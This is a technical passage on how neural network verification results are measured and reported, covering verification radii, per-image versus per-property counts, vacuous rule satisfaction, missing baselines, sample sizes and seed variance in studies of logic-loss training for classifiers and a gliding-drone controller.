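One argument against checking only the smaller radius is that the loss penalised violations across the full cube, so a high rate at half the radius doesn't show whether training achieved its aim. Researchers might also choose the radius after seeing the results. This could matter a lot, since DL2's apparent gain in the clothing experiment nearly triples at half the radius. The baseline has no training radius, so it gives no reason to prefer one radius over another.

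Verifying over a smaller radius than the one used in training is easiest to defend if the radius comes from the application, or if the researchers fixed it before the experiment and also publish the full-radius result. Flinkow and colleagues publish both results. They also use half the training radius throughout, which leaves less room to pick favourable radii than choosing a different fraction for each rule.

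Each rule has only one training radius, so the experiments can't show whether the extra margin was worth having. Finding out would require a second set of networks trained and verified at 0.1. The comparison might show that training at 0.2 helps, or that it wastes effort on a region nobody needs. Similarly, if networks are trained at 0.2 with one logic and at 0.1 with another, comparing them at 0.1 mixes the effect of the logic with that of the training radius.

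### When the region is not a cube

Some specifications measure the size of the region by how many pixels an attacker may change. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies image classifiers against changes to a few pixels and calls this number the "radius". A 28 × 28 greyscale image has about 80 million possible sets of three pixels, 16 billion of four and 2.4 trillion of five. FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the candidate instances with three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five, using a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks.

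The paper also gives an overall rate of 87.8%, or 2,799 of 3,189 instances, across sizes from three to six pixels. This average depends on the number of instances of each size. The researchers tested two of the hardest networks only with three pixels, as earlier work had done. Adding more three-pixel instances would probably have raised the overall rate without any improvement in the method. When a comparison of logic losses averages over several radii, the average can likewise hide the effect of how many instances were tested at each radius.

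For text, even the meaning of a small region is unclear. Every point in a cube around an image is another image, but Flinkow and colleagues note in their 2025 framework paper that a ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied this problem with two classifiers, one for recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot and one for recognising medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which the classifier takes as input. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around the embedding, but most points in that region don't correspond to any sentence.

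The paper therefore uses two measures. *Verifiability* is the share of regions that the verifier proves. *Generalisability* is how many unseen sentences the proved regions contain. To measure it, Casadio and colleagues automatically generate variants of the known sentences, with typing errors, changed words or entirely new phrasing, and check whether the variants' embeddings fall inside those regions.

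They found that smaller balls were easier to verify but less likely to contain another sentence. At radius zero, every correctly classified sentence would count as verified, but each proof would cover only that sentence. A very high verified rate on text can therefore be almost useless in practice.

A better shape can improve both measures. Casadio and colleagues replace the cube around one sentence with a box around the embeddings of a sentence and several of its variants, and rotate the box to fit them more closely. In two dimensions, if a sentence lies at (0, 0) and its variant at (0.2, 0.01), a square centred on the sentence needs a radius of 0.2 to include the variant, which gives it an area of 0.16. A rectangle with the two points at opposite corners has an area of 0.002, so it contains far fewer irrelevant points on which the classifier could fail.

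In the researchers' experiments, the boxes built from variants were more verifiable and more generalisable than the cubes and balls. They compared the regions' volumes and concluded that the improvement came partly from a better size and partly from a more precise shape. Training also worked better when the PGD search ran inside such boxes. When the boxes were built from the most sophisticated variants, this training made the networks more verifiable whichever kind of region the researchers used for verification.

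Including more sentences in a region isn't always good, because some may have a different meaning. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was a question about whether the listener enjoyed conversations. If the embedding of that sentence lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The researchers call this an embedding error and recommend reporting its frequency alongside the other two measures.

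For images, generalisability in this sense would probably be close to zero too. Two handwritten sevens usually differ by almost the full range of brightness in at least one pixel, so even a cube of radius 0.4 is unlikely to contain another test image. The proofs are still useful because the points inside the cube are meaningful pictures that differ slightly from the original, but they only cover these small disturbances and don't extend to new handwriting.

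### Curves and the largest verified radius

Instead of choosing one or two radii, researchers can look for the largest radius at which each image's proof succeeds. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call the largest safe radius the critical ε. Once we have it for every image, the true rate at any radius r follows directly:

true rate at r = (number of images with critical ε of at least r) / (number of images).

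When plotted against r, this rate never rises as r grows, and the area under the curve is the average critical ε. The 2025 table of DL2 and fuzzy logic results gives a coarse version of such a curve, with results at five radii.

Bosman and colleagues first applied this to 12 ordinary MNIST classifiers, using 100 training and 100 test images. At radius 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, a network called "net" was robust on 100% of its training images and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At 0.04, net fell to 49% and relu_4_1024 to 66%. Net did better at the smaller radius because even its least robust image remains robust up to a radius of 0.013, compared with only 0.005 for relu_4_1024. On average, however, images remain robust up to a larger radius on relu_4_1024 (0.073) than on net (0.042).

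These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified to begin with, one for net and seven for relu_4_1024. If we count them as failures, net still leads at 0.012 and relu_4_1024 still leads at 0.04, but both leads are now about 13 points. A comparison of training methods should include misclassified images when the rule concerns the correct class, because a logic loss can change the accuracy.

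Two networks can also have nearly the same average critical ε even though their robustness curves cross. The averages for relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 are 0.073 and 0.071, but relu_4_1024 is more robust at radii below 0.06, and net_256x6 is more robust from 0.08 upwards. A reader who saw only the averages, and not the full curves, could wrongly conclude that it makes no difference which network one chooses.

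### What a curve costs

A proof at one radius also holds at smaller radii, and a counterexample also holds at larger ones, so finding the critical ε doesn't require testing every radius. Bosman and colleagues used 200 candidates between 0.001 and 0.399. An ordinary binary search starts with the middle candidate. A proof there rules out a lower critical ε, and a counterexample rules out a higher one, so eight queries are enough if each returns a proof or a counterexample.

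A timeout breaks this procedure because it doesn't indicate which half to discard. The researchers therefore ran two queries at different radii at the same time. A proof at the larger radius meant they could stop the query at the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius meant they could stop the query at the larger one. With a one-hour limit per query, this took about 12 queries and nearly two hours per image. With a 30-second limit, 12 queries would need at most six minutes of processor time, compared with two and a half minutes for five fixed radii.

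Timeouts can also leave the critical ε known only to within a range. If the verifier finds a proof at radius 0.05 and a counterexample at 0.09, but times out at every radius it tries in between, the critical ε is somewhere from 0.05 up to 0.09. Bosman and colleagues draw one curve from the largest proved radii and another from the smallest radii with a counterexample, and shade the area between them. At each radius, the first curve corresponds to the strict verified rate and the second to the upper rate.

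For the 12 ordinary classifiers, timeouts or other errors left such a gap in only 61 of 2,301 searches. Adversarial training made gaps much more common. For a small network called "nn", the share of searches on test images that left a gap rose from 5% after ordinary training to 31% and 35% after two kinds of adversarial training. Training with logic losses relies on the same kind of search for bad inputs as adversarial training, so its curves may have similar gaps.

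The gaps matter most in an experiment by Bosman and colleagues that comes close to the missing comparison of training radii. They examined one convolutional MNIST network after ordinary training, after PGD training at 0.1 and after PGD training at 0.3, and searched across all the radii. Only training at 0.3 clearly increased the proved radii. But the average gap was 0.053 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.016 for the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that gaps of this size hid some of the improvement, so the proved radii alone may understate the benefit of training at 0.1.

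Bosman and colleagues suggest that researchers could test a few images and estimate the rest of the curve by fitting a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the critical ε values follow a bell curve. This could spare them from testing many more images. For 11 of the 12 ordinary classifiers, a statistical test found no significant departure from this distribution. However, the same test did find one for most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks, so this shortcut is risky for networks trained with a logic loss.

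## What counts as one success

A verified rate of 60% can mean that, for 60 of 100 test images, a specification holds within a fixed radius of the image, or that an aircraft control network obeys six of ten safety rules. These two results support very different conclusions about untested inputs.

### Images and whole specifications

Both main experiments count the test images for which Marabou proves the specification throughout the cube around the image. These cubes almost never contain a new image. In the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues point out that even verifying all 10,000 MNIST test images would guarantee nothing about other data. The percentage verified is still useful as an estimate. If the test images are a random sample of the images the network will be given, and Marabou verifies 80% of them, it would probably verify about 80% of new images too. But the percentage doesn't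 show which ones, so a guarantee for a particular new image requires running the verifier on it.

A per-property tally counts whole specifications, each of which is true or false over a region of inputs fixed in advance. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. One property applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. A proof covers every combination of inputs within these limits, including unrecorded ones, but guarantees nothing outside them. A single counterexample makes the whole property false, even if that combination hardly ever occurs in flight.

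Nobody knows how to write bounds on 784 pixels that include every handwritten seven and exclude everything else, so image researchers use cubes around known images instead. Limits on sensor readings are much easier to set in advance because the readings have physical meanings. But the share of properties a network satisfies is a poor estimate of how it would do on other properties. The ten ACAS Xu properties aren't a random sample of possible rules, so a network that satisfies eight of them isn't "80% safe".

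### Several queries for one image

Some specifications need several queries per image, for example one for each wrong class that might outscore the correct one. Suppose an experiment has 500 images with ten queries each, and the verifier proves 4,750 of the 5,000 queries, or 95%. An image is fully verified only if the verifier proves all ten of its queries. The share of such images depends on where the 250 unproved queries fall:

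- If they all belong to the same 25 images, 475 images are fully verified, or 95%.
- If they belong to 250 different images, only 250 are fully verified, or 50%.
- If each query fails independently with a probability of 5%, the expected share is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

In general, if each image has k queries and a share q of all queries is proved, the share of fully verified images is at most q and at least 1 − k(1 − q), or zero if that is negative. If the queries succeed independently, it is qᵏ. Failures probably cluster, because an image that the network barely recognises is likely to fail several comparisons, so 60% may be too low.

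Counting images instead of queries can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two networks are tested on 500 images, with ten queries per image. Network A has 95% of its queries proved, with one failure on each of 250 images. Network B has 90% proved, with all its failures on 50 images. A leads by 5 percentage points if we count queries, but B leads by 40 if we count images with every query proved.

Counting queries also gives some images more weight than others. In the clothing and footwear rule of May 2026, a garment's class must outscore three footwear classes, while a shoe's class must outscore five clothing classes. If each comparison were a separate query, each garment image would count three times and each shoe image five times. Flinkow and colleagues avoid this by defining the verified rate as a share of test images.

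### One set of proofs, three percentages

In their work on proof certificates, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on four ACAS Xu properties for each of 45 networks. It proved 113 of the 180 queries, or 62.8%. That total is compatible with very different results by property and by network:

| How the 113 proofs might be spread | Queries proved | Properties proved on all 45 networks | Networks with all four properties proved |
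|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties on every network, a third on 23 networks | 62.8% | 50% | 0% |
| All four properties on 28 networks, one property on another | 62.8% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Evenly across properties and networks | 62.8% | 0% | 0% |

These arrangements are hypothetical, because the published total doesn't show how the successes are distributed. The most useful percentage depends on how the networks are used. The 45 networks cover different configurations of a single system, so a rule protects the aircraft only if it holds on every network it applies to. If the networks were instead 45 candidates for a single controller, the person choosing would want to know which ones satisfy all four rules.

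"Property" can mean either a specification or a single check of that specification on one network, so a count of proved properties can be ambiguous. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the benchmark has ten properties. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 instances. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) calls all 186 of these "safety properties". A tool could fail on six of the ten properties and still prove 180 of the 186 instances, or 96.8%.

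The denominator of a success rate can also vary between studies. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports verifying properties 1, 3 and 4 for all networks "to which they apply". The competition applies these properties to every network, so a pair that one study leaves out could count as a failure in another. Kaulen and colleagues list the outcome of each instance in the 2025 competition, so readers can regroup the results.

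### The gliding drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a controller meant to keep a centimetre-scale drone gliding down along a straight line by shifting its centre of mass. They wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone would eventually stay within a small distance y\* of the line. No available tool could prove this. Marabou doesn't support the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, which computes the states a system can reach, doesn't support unlimited time.

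They therefore verified rules about single commands, for all inputs within the range of the training data. The controller must make the drone pitch down when it is at least y\* above the line, and pitch up when it is at least y\* below. When the drone is near the line and at a moderate angle, the command must be intermediate. If the drone is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the controller must make it pitch up.

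The researchers compared an ordinary network, one with adversarial training, and networks trained with DL2 or Gödel logic for particular rules. The logic losses used y\* = 2. For each rule, the table gives the smallest y\* at which Marabou could verify it:

| Rule | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Below the line: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
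| Near the line: intermediate command | Never verified | Never verified | Not reported | Not reported |
| Just above the line, descending fast: pitch up | Always verified | Always verified | Always verified | Always verified |

Training improved the pitch-down rule, but the result is still far from the value of 2 used in training. The drone's horizontal position in the data ranges only from 0.48 to 41.7, and Kessler and colleagues conclude that the verified regions around the line are too wide to be useful in practice.

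A count of verified rules would have hidden this improvement or exaggerated it, depending on y\*. At y\* = 2, every network satisfies only the last rule in the table, so training appears to have no effect. At 35, the three trained versions also satisfy the pitch-down rule, which doubles their count from one to two. At 50, the ordinary network satisfies it as well, and the advantage disappears. The smallest verified y\* is therefore more informative than the count, much as a curve over several radii is more informative than a result at a single radius.

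Kessler and colleagues used CORA to check whole flights of 20 seconds. They proved that the adversarially trained controller brings the drone to within 2 of the line, while the ordinary controller failed the test. Checking a whole flight is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. However, the proof covers only starting heights between 1.43 and 4.29 above the line. The other five starting values were fixed, so it doesn't cover a drone that starts at a different speed or angle.

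 The proof therefore doesn't cover a drone that starts at a different speed or angle.

In their general framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues train controllers for the same drone on four rules, but report only results from random samples and attacks. For the pitch-down rule, constraint security rises from 34.38% for the baseline to 98.44% with DL2. For the other three rules, it rises from 0% to between 71.88% and 95.31%, depending on the rule and the logic. All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test inputs, so 98.44% would mean the attack succeeded on one of them. For their MNIST experiment, they also report only attack scores, which rise from 0.49% to 92.38% with DL2. In March 2026, slides by Flinkow and Monahan still gave only sample and attack scores for the drone.

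We can't compare the 98.44% with the verified thresholds of Kessler and colleagues. The framework paper uses a separate region around each test input, because its training method needs constant bounds for each input variable and "above the line" depends on two variables. Its controllers are also larger, with 96 hidden units instead of 11. The two papers report opposite results for ordinary training on the rule about a fast descent just above the line. Marabou verified the rule for Kessler and colleagues' network, but the framework paper's baseline broke it at every random point tested. The different networks and regions could explain this. It may also be that no input in Kessler and colleagues' region meets all the rule's conditions, which would make the rule true of any network. A verifier could check this by searching for an input that does.

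### Measures between all and nothing

In an all-or-nothing count, a property that fails at one point in a million counts the same as one that fails everywhere. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring how much of the region is safe. For example, suppose a network outputs y = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and y must not exceed 0.9. The rule fails only when x is above 0.9, which is 5% of the region, so the all-or-nothing count records a failure even though 95% of the region is safe.

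If we split the region into eight equal parts, the verifier can prove the rule on seven of them, or 87.5% of the region. Splitting the last part, from 0.75 to 1, into four gives two more proofs, up to 0.875, and raises the verified share to 93.75%. The rule fails everywhere between 0.9375 and 1, so the safe share is at most 96.875%. The rule holds on only part of the remaining piece, between 0.875 and 0.9375, and splitting it further would bring both bounds closer to the true 95%.

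In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues estimate the probability that a random input violates the property. If all inputs in the region are equally likely, this probability is the share of the region's volume where the property fails. An engineer can instead give more weight to inputs that occur more often.

If a random input has a 10⁻¹¹ probability of violating the property, ten billion ordinary samples have only about a 10% chance of including a violation. Webb and colleagues therefore estimate the probability in stages. They draw 10,000 inputs, keep the 10% that come closest to violating the property, copy these, and move the copies around at random while keeping them at least as close to a violation as the cutoff for that 10%. Then they repeat the process. Each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so if 40% of the points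 violate the property after six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

The staged method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties whose truth was already known. The network satisfied 328 and violated 172, and the method found a counterexample for every violated property, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion points missed the eight violations whose counterexamples were rarest, so it would have put the share of satisfied properties at 67.2% instead of 65.6%.

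An estimated violation probability of zero does not prove that there are no violations. Webb and colleagues also warn that probability may be the wrong measure if an adversary chooses the inputs, because an attacker needs only one violation, however rare. For example, when the rule in the May 2026 experiment required the correct class to score highest, the MNIST baseline satisfied it at 94.0% of random points in the cubes, yet Marabou found a counterexample for every image.

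*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on such a probability instead of estimating it from samples. It reports the gap between the bounds as the unknown probability, which is analogous to the share of unresolved images when success is counted by image.

### Rules that are too easy to satisfy

A correct proof can be of little use if the rule is weaker than the researchers intended. In the 2025 MNIST experiment, Flinkow and colleagues had to apply the threshold of 3.0 to the correct digit's raw output because Marabou couldn't handle probabilities. A network can satisfy this rule by making all its outputs large. If the correct digit scores 5 and a wrong one scores 9, the rule holds even though the prediction is wrong.

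Adding the same positive constant to all ten outputs raises the correct digit's score without changing the predicted digit, the probabilities or the prediction loss. If the correct digit's lowest score anywhere in the 500 cubes were −20, adding 23 to every output would raise the true rate to 100%. We can't tell from the published results how much of the gain from logic training came from such a shift. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest also requiring the other nine outputs to stay below the threshold, which would take ten queries per image instead of one.

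The May 2026 results show how much the wording matters. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.2, QLL and STL both have a verified rate of 99.0% when the correct class only has to stay above a threshold. When it has to score highest, QLL falls to 23.2% and STL to 0%. (The researchers trained separate networks for each rule.)

The rule against opposite dice faces also has a trivial solution, which is to predict no faces at all. The "exactly one" rule excludes this solution, and QLL's best verified rate for that rule is only 14.7%, compared with 82.9% for the weaker one. Networks trained on the weaker rule predicted faces correctly on most of the original photographs, but they could still satisfy the rule elsewhere in the cube by no longer predicting some of those faces.

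Kessler and colleagues also had to weaken the robustness rule in their drone study. They wanted the output to change by at most L times the change in the input, but they couldn't include the input distance in the formula, so they allowed any change up to L/ε. At a radius of ε = 0.001, the original rule allows a change of at most 0.001 × L, while the verified rule allows 1,000 × L, a million times as much.

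Even a standard benchmark rule can change from one paper to another, so a network could satisfy one version and violate the other. In ACAS Xu, the network chooses the option with the lowest score. The framework paper describes property 2 as requiring that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which means it must never be the worst option. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* describes the same property as forbidding "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, which would mean that the network may never choose it.

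### Implications that never apply

An implication "if A, then B" is *vacuously* satisfied whenever A is false, so a network can be trained to satisfy it by making A false. Flinkow and colleagues measured this in their 2025 comparison, using a rule about even and odd digits. If the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The other half of the rule swaps even and odd.

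The two halves can't both apply, since that would need a total probability of at least 1.2. The share of cases in which neither applies is therefore the sum of the two vacuous shares minus 100%:

| Logic | Even half vacuous | Odd half vacuous | Both vacuous | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.75% | 55.54% | 18.3% | 25.18% |
| DL2 | 16.97% | 90.52% | 7.5% | 72.39% |
| Gödel | 94.45% | 94.96% | 89.4% | 89.47% |
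| Goguen | 70.45% | 59.58% | 30.0% | 48.27% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 52.34% | 55.10% | 7.4% | 77.59% |
| Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach (two versions), Yager | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.57% to 99.94% |

With Gödel logic, constraint security is 89.47%, but the whole rule is vacuous in 89.4% of cases. If both figures cover the same points, nearly all of the successes could be vacuous.

The four logics in the last row have the best scores, and their networks learned a different shortcut. According to the formula, they give the even digits a total probability of at least 0.6, whatever the picture shows. (The paper's explanation swaps even and odd.) This hardly affects accuracy, which stays near 91%. For a picture of a 7, the network can give 0.20 to the 7 and 0.16 to each of the five even digits. The 7 is still the most probable digit, and the even digits total 0.80, which is more than three times 0.20.

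On CIFAR-10, the shortcut did sharply reduce accuracy. Part of the rule required "dog" to be at least as probable as "frog" whenever "cat" had a probability of at least 0.1. Some networks satisfied this by giving "cat" a low probability even for pictures of cats. With Łukasiewicz logic, constraint security rose from 36.96% to 97.07%, while accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. DL2 avoided this drop, with a constraint security of 61.69% and an accuracy of 65.54%.

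These scores come from attacks, but a verifier would count vacuous cases as successes too. To separate them, it could check whether any input in the region makes the "if" part true. If it proves that none does, the success is vacuous.

The clothing and footwear rule probably includes vacuous successes of this kind. Flinkow and colleagues list five clothing classes and three footwear classes, which leaves out two of Fashion-MNIST's ten classes, trousers and bags. The rule requires nothing for images of these two classes, which make up a fifth of the test set. This would explain why all five baseline networks had a verified rate of exactly 19.0% at radius 0.1, so the repeated figure may not be a misprint. If 19 of 100 images show trousers or bags, Marabou proved the rule for none of the other 81. On those 81 images, DL2's rate would be 14.8% instead of 31.0%, and QLL's with p = 5 would be 84.2%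 instead of 87.2%.

### Verified and correctly classified

One safeguard is to count an image as a success only if the verifier proves the rule and the network also classifies the original image correctly. A network that makes all its outputs large would then get no credit for images it misclassifies. If V is the verified percentage and A is the accuracy on the same images, the combined percentage is at most the smaller of V and A, and at least V + A − 100 (or zero, if that is negative).

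For the threshold rule on Fashion-MNIST, QLL has a verified rate of 99.0% and an accuracy of 86.7%. If the accuracy is the same on the images used for verification, between 85.7% and 86.7% of them are both verified and correctly classified, and at least 12.3% are verified but misclassified. For DL2, with 15.2% verified and an accuracy of 87.0%, the share that is both verified and correctly classified could be anywhere from 2.2% to 15.2%. Narrowing this range requires the results for each image. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share only if verification and correct classification are independent.

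The combined count adds no information when the rule already requires the correct class to score highest, because the cube includes the original image. With the threshold rule, the combined count doesn't show that the network keeps the right answer elsewhere in the cube, because a network can classify the original image correctly and satisfy the rule throughout the cube, yet still change its prediction after a small disturbance.

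## Baselines, samples and the choice of which model to report

The gain from logic training is measured against a baseline network, so a weak baseline can enlarge it. In the May 2026 comparison, the baseline was trained with neither a logic loss nor adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors). The logic-trained networks had both, because the logic loss penalised the points that the PGD attack found. On MNIST, for the rule that the correct class must score highest, the verified rate is 46.0% for QLL and 0% for the baseline. That 46-point gain combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of writing the rule in a particular logic.

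### The missing control

The simplest control is a network trained with the ordinary prediction loss on points found by PGD, using the same radius and number of steps and restarts. Any improvement it shows over the baseline doesn't require a logic. A fuller design would add two mixed versions, one that searches with the logic loss and trains with the prediction loss and one that does the reverse, because a logic might work well for only one of these steps. On the Gödel network in the same MNIST experiment, an attack using the Gödel loss fails to find a violation on 94.7% of the images, while an attack using the QLL loss fails on only 0.3%. The Gödel search probably supplied few useful points during training, so the network's verified rate of 0% doesn't show what the Gödel loss could achieve with better points.

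For this rule, one setting of QLL is itself the control. The QLL loss is

(1/p) · log Σᵢ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c)),

where y_c is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over all ten classes. With p = 1, this is exactly the cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers. If three classes score 4, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, both are log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.35. Training with QLL at p = 1 would therefore be ordinary adversarial training. The published MNIST runs use p = 5, which multiplies the score differences by five and divides the final result by five. That is still a close relative of cross-entropy, so much of the 46-point gain may have little to do with logic. Five more training runs at p = 1 would help to settle the matter. The clothing and footwear rule needs a separate control, because it compares the correct class only with classes from the opposite group.

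The drone study by Kessler and colleagues includes an adversarially trained network. On the pitch-down rule, adversarial training alone reduced the smallest verified distance from the line by as much as DL2 did, and by 16 units compared with 19 for Gödel logic. On the pitch-up rule, neither adversarial training nor a logic loss made any difference. This evidence is thin, with one figure per network, but it is a good reason not to credit the logic with the whole reduction.

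The control won't always verify well. When Mao and colleagues trained a large network with PGD alone, they could verify none of the first ten images. Comparisons between two logics are also less affected by the problem. QLL's lead over DL2 can't come from adversarial training itself, since both networks had it, but it may come from QLL's better search.

### What 500 images or 68 can settle

Suppose a network's true rate over all possible images is r, and the verifier checks n images drawn at random. The standard error of the measured rate is

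√(r(1 − r)/n).

At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the 500 images of the 2025 comparison, 5 points for 100 images (the probable size of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST subsets in 2026) and 6.1 points for the 68 dice photographs. About 95% of samples give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate, so a measured 50% on the dice is compatible with a true rate of about 38% to 62%. One photograph changes the measured rate by 1.5 points. The 68 photographs are the whole test set, so the uncertainty is about the rate on other photographs of dice.

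The formula wrongly gives an error of zero at 0% and 100%. In their March 2026 slides, Flinkow and Monahan reported a verified rate of 100% for their new logic on the dice at radius 4/255. A network with a true rate of 95.7% would still be verified on all 68 photographs about one time in 20.

### Two networks on the same images

Testing two networks on the same images removes some of the sampling error from the difference between their scores, because an easy sample raises both. At radius 0.3, Flinkow and colleagues verified 183 of 500 images for DL2 and 157 for fuzzy logic, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. If these were two separate samples, the gap would have a standard error of 3.0 points and could easily be due to chance.

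McNemar's test uses only the images on which the two networks differ. Let b be the number of images verified only for DL2 and c the number verified only for fuzzy logic. If the networks are equally good, each of these images is like a coin toss, and (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here b − c is always 26, but b + c depends on how many images Marabou verified for both:

| Verified for both networks | Only DL2 (b) | Only fuzzy logic (c) | (b − c)²/(b + c) |
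|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 | 157 | 2.0 |
| 83 | 100 | 74 | 3.9 |
| 157 | 26 | 0 | 26.0 |

The same published totals could therefore be either weak or overwhelming evidence for DL2. If success on the two networks were independent, about 57 images would be verified for both, which is too few to pass the test.

Networks tend to fail verification on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six networks, each trained with a different kind of certified training, which uses provable bounds in the loss. For each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, they counted how many of the networks the verifier could certify. At radius 0.3, it certified all six on 9,180 images, compared with 6,816 expected if failures were independent. It certified none on 452 images, compared with almost zero expected. On the other 368 images, it certified some networks but not others. Failures may overlap less among networks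 trained with DL2 and fuzzy logic, but a list of results for each image would be enough to check this.

At radius 0.4, the DL2 network has 73 proofs and the fuzzy-logic network has 27. The overlap between the two sets of proved images doesn't affect the conclusion, because the test statistic is 21 even if they have no image in common. Leaving aside the timeouts, chance in the choice of images can't explain that gap. Chance in training still could, because the comparison has only one network of each kind.

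### Five training runs

A number called the seed fixes the random initial weights and the order of the images in training. Over five seeds, the May 2026 verified rates for the MNIST rule that the correct class must score highest are 46.0 ± 23.2% for QLL and 10.4 ± 21.6% for DL2. The ± values are standard deviations, which measure how much individual runs vary, not how uncertain the average is. Dividing them by √5 gives the standard errors of the averages, 10.4 points for QLL and 9.7 for DL2. The 35.6-point difference has a standard error of 14.2 points, and its usual 95% interval runs from about 3 to 68 points.

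Even that interval is rough, because it assumes the runs follow a bell curve, and DL2's clearly don't. Five percentages can have a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 21.6 only if one of them is about 49 and the other four add up to about 3, so DL2 training worked once and failed four times. QLL's worst run must be above 4%, since no value among five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from their mean. Every QLL run therefore beat at least four of the five DL2 runs, but DL2's one good run beat QLL's average. A researcher who trained DL2 only once could have published a result of about 49% or one of 3% or less.

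The standard deviation over seeds doesn't measure variation from the choice of images, which is the same for every seed, or from anything else the researchers held fixed, such as the network's design or the learning rate. With only five runs, it is also a poor estimate of the spread across seeds. Even if the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

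Some of the dice results appear to come from fewer than five runs. At half the training radius, Gödel logic's verified rate on the "exactly one" rule is 30.1 ± 11.4%. Five runs on 68 photographs make 340 queries, and no whole number of proofs out of 340 rounds to 30.1%. Two runs with 26 and 15 proofs would match both the mean and the standard deviation. The results for the other three fuzzy logics on this rule fit two or three runs. This further weakens the evidence for their small lead over the baseline at that radius.

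Repeating an experiment can also change the result. In March, Flinkow and Monahan gave single figures for the rule against opposite dice faces at radius 4/255, with 51.5% for DL2 and 20.6% for the baseline. In May, the averages were 13.5 ± 16.2% and 12.4 ± 12.1%, so DL2's advantage fell from about 31 points to about one. Random seed variation probably doesn't explain the whole change, because none of the five DL2 runs in May can have exceeded 42.5%. The March slides give no training radius, and training at a larger radius might explain the higher figure.

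### Choosing a parameter and an epoch

QLL's best result for clothing and footwear is 97.4% with p = 1, which is in the appendix. The main table shows 87.2%, with p = 5. The other two settings, p = 2 and p = 10, give 90.4% and 88.0%.

Choosing the best of several results on the test images biases the reported figure upwards, because the best result is likely to have benefited from chance. The average standard error for these four settings is about 4.3 points. If all four were equally good and their runs independent, the best would still average more than four points above their common true rate. The 97.4% is 6.6 points above the average of the four, so p = 1 may be little better than the rest. This bias doesn't matter for the comparison with DL2, since even the weakest setting leads by 56 points.

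On the rule against opposite dice faces, whether QLL or STL has the higher verified rate depends on the parameter setting. STL is ahead when both logics use 1 or 5, and QLL is ahead when both use 2 or 10. Taking the best setting of each puts QLL ahead by half a percentage point, 82.9% to 82.4%. DL2 has no such parameter, so it gets one attempt, while QLL and STL get four each.

For the 2025 training tables, Flinkow and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, and reported the best result from the last five. They judged results by the product of prediction accuracy and constraint security on the test set. If those five epochs were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be 1.2 points too high on average. A method with more erratic scores would gain more. This bias is tiny compared with a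 rise in security from 0.02% to 80.82%, but it could easily determine which of two fuzzy logics ranks higher on the even and odd digits rule, where they have 99.94% and 99.93%.

The usual remedy is a validation set. Researchers set aside part of the training data, use it to choose the epoch and the parameters, and run the chosen network on the test set once. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so researchers can set aside several thousand. The dice set has only 272 training photographs, so cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part and averages the results, would be better. Using p = 5 for every rule, as the main table does, also prevents selection if the researchers fixed that value before seeing any test results.

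### Accuracy given up for verified gains

A network can become easier to verify by becoming worse at its original task. In the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers to keep their outputs stable under small changes. Constraint security rose from 0.02% to 80.82% with DL2 and 93.47% with fuzzy logic, while accuracy fell from 99.17% to 92.97% and 91.02%, respectively. The DL2 network therefore makes more than eight times as many mistakes as the baseline, and the fuzzy logic network almost eleven times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 89.79% to 79.22% with DL2 and 75.23% with fuzzy logic.

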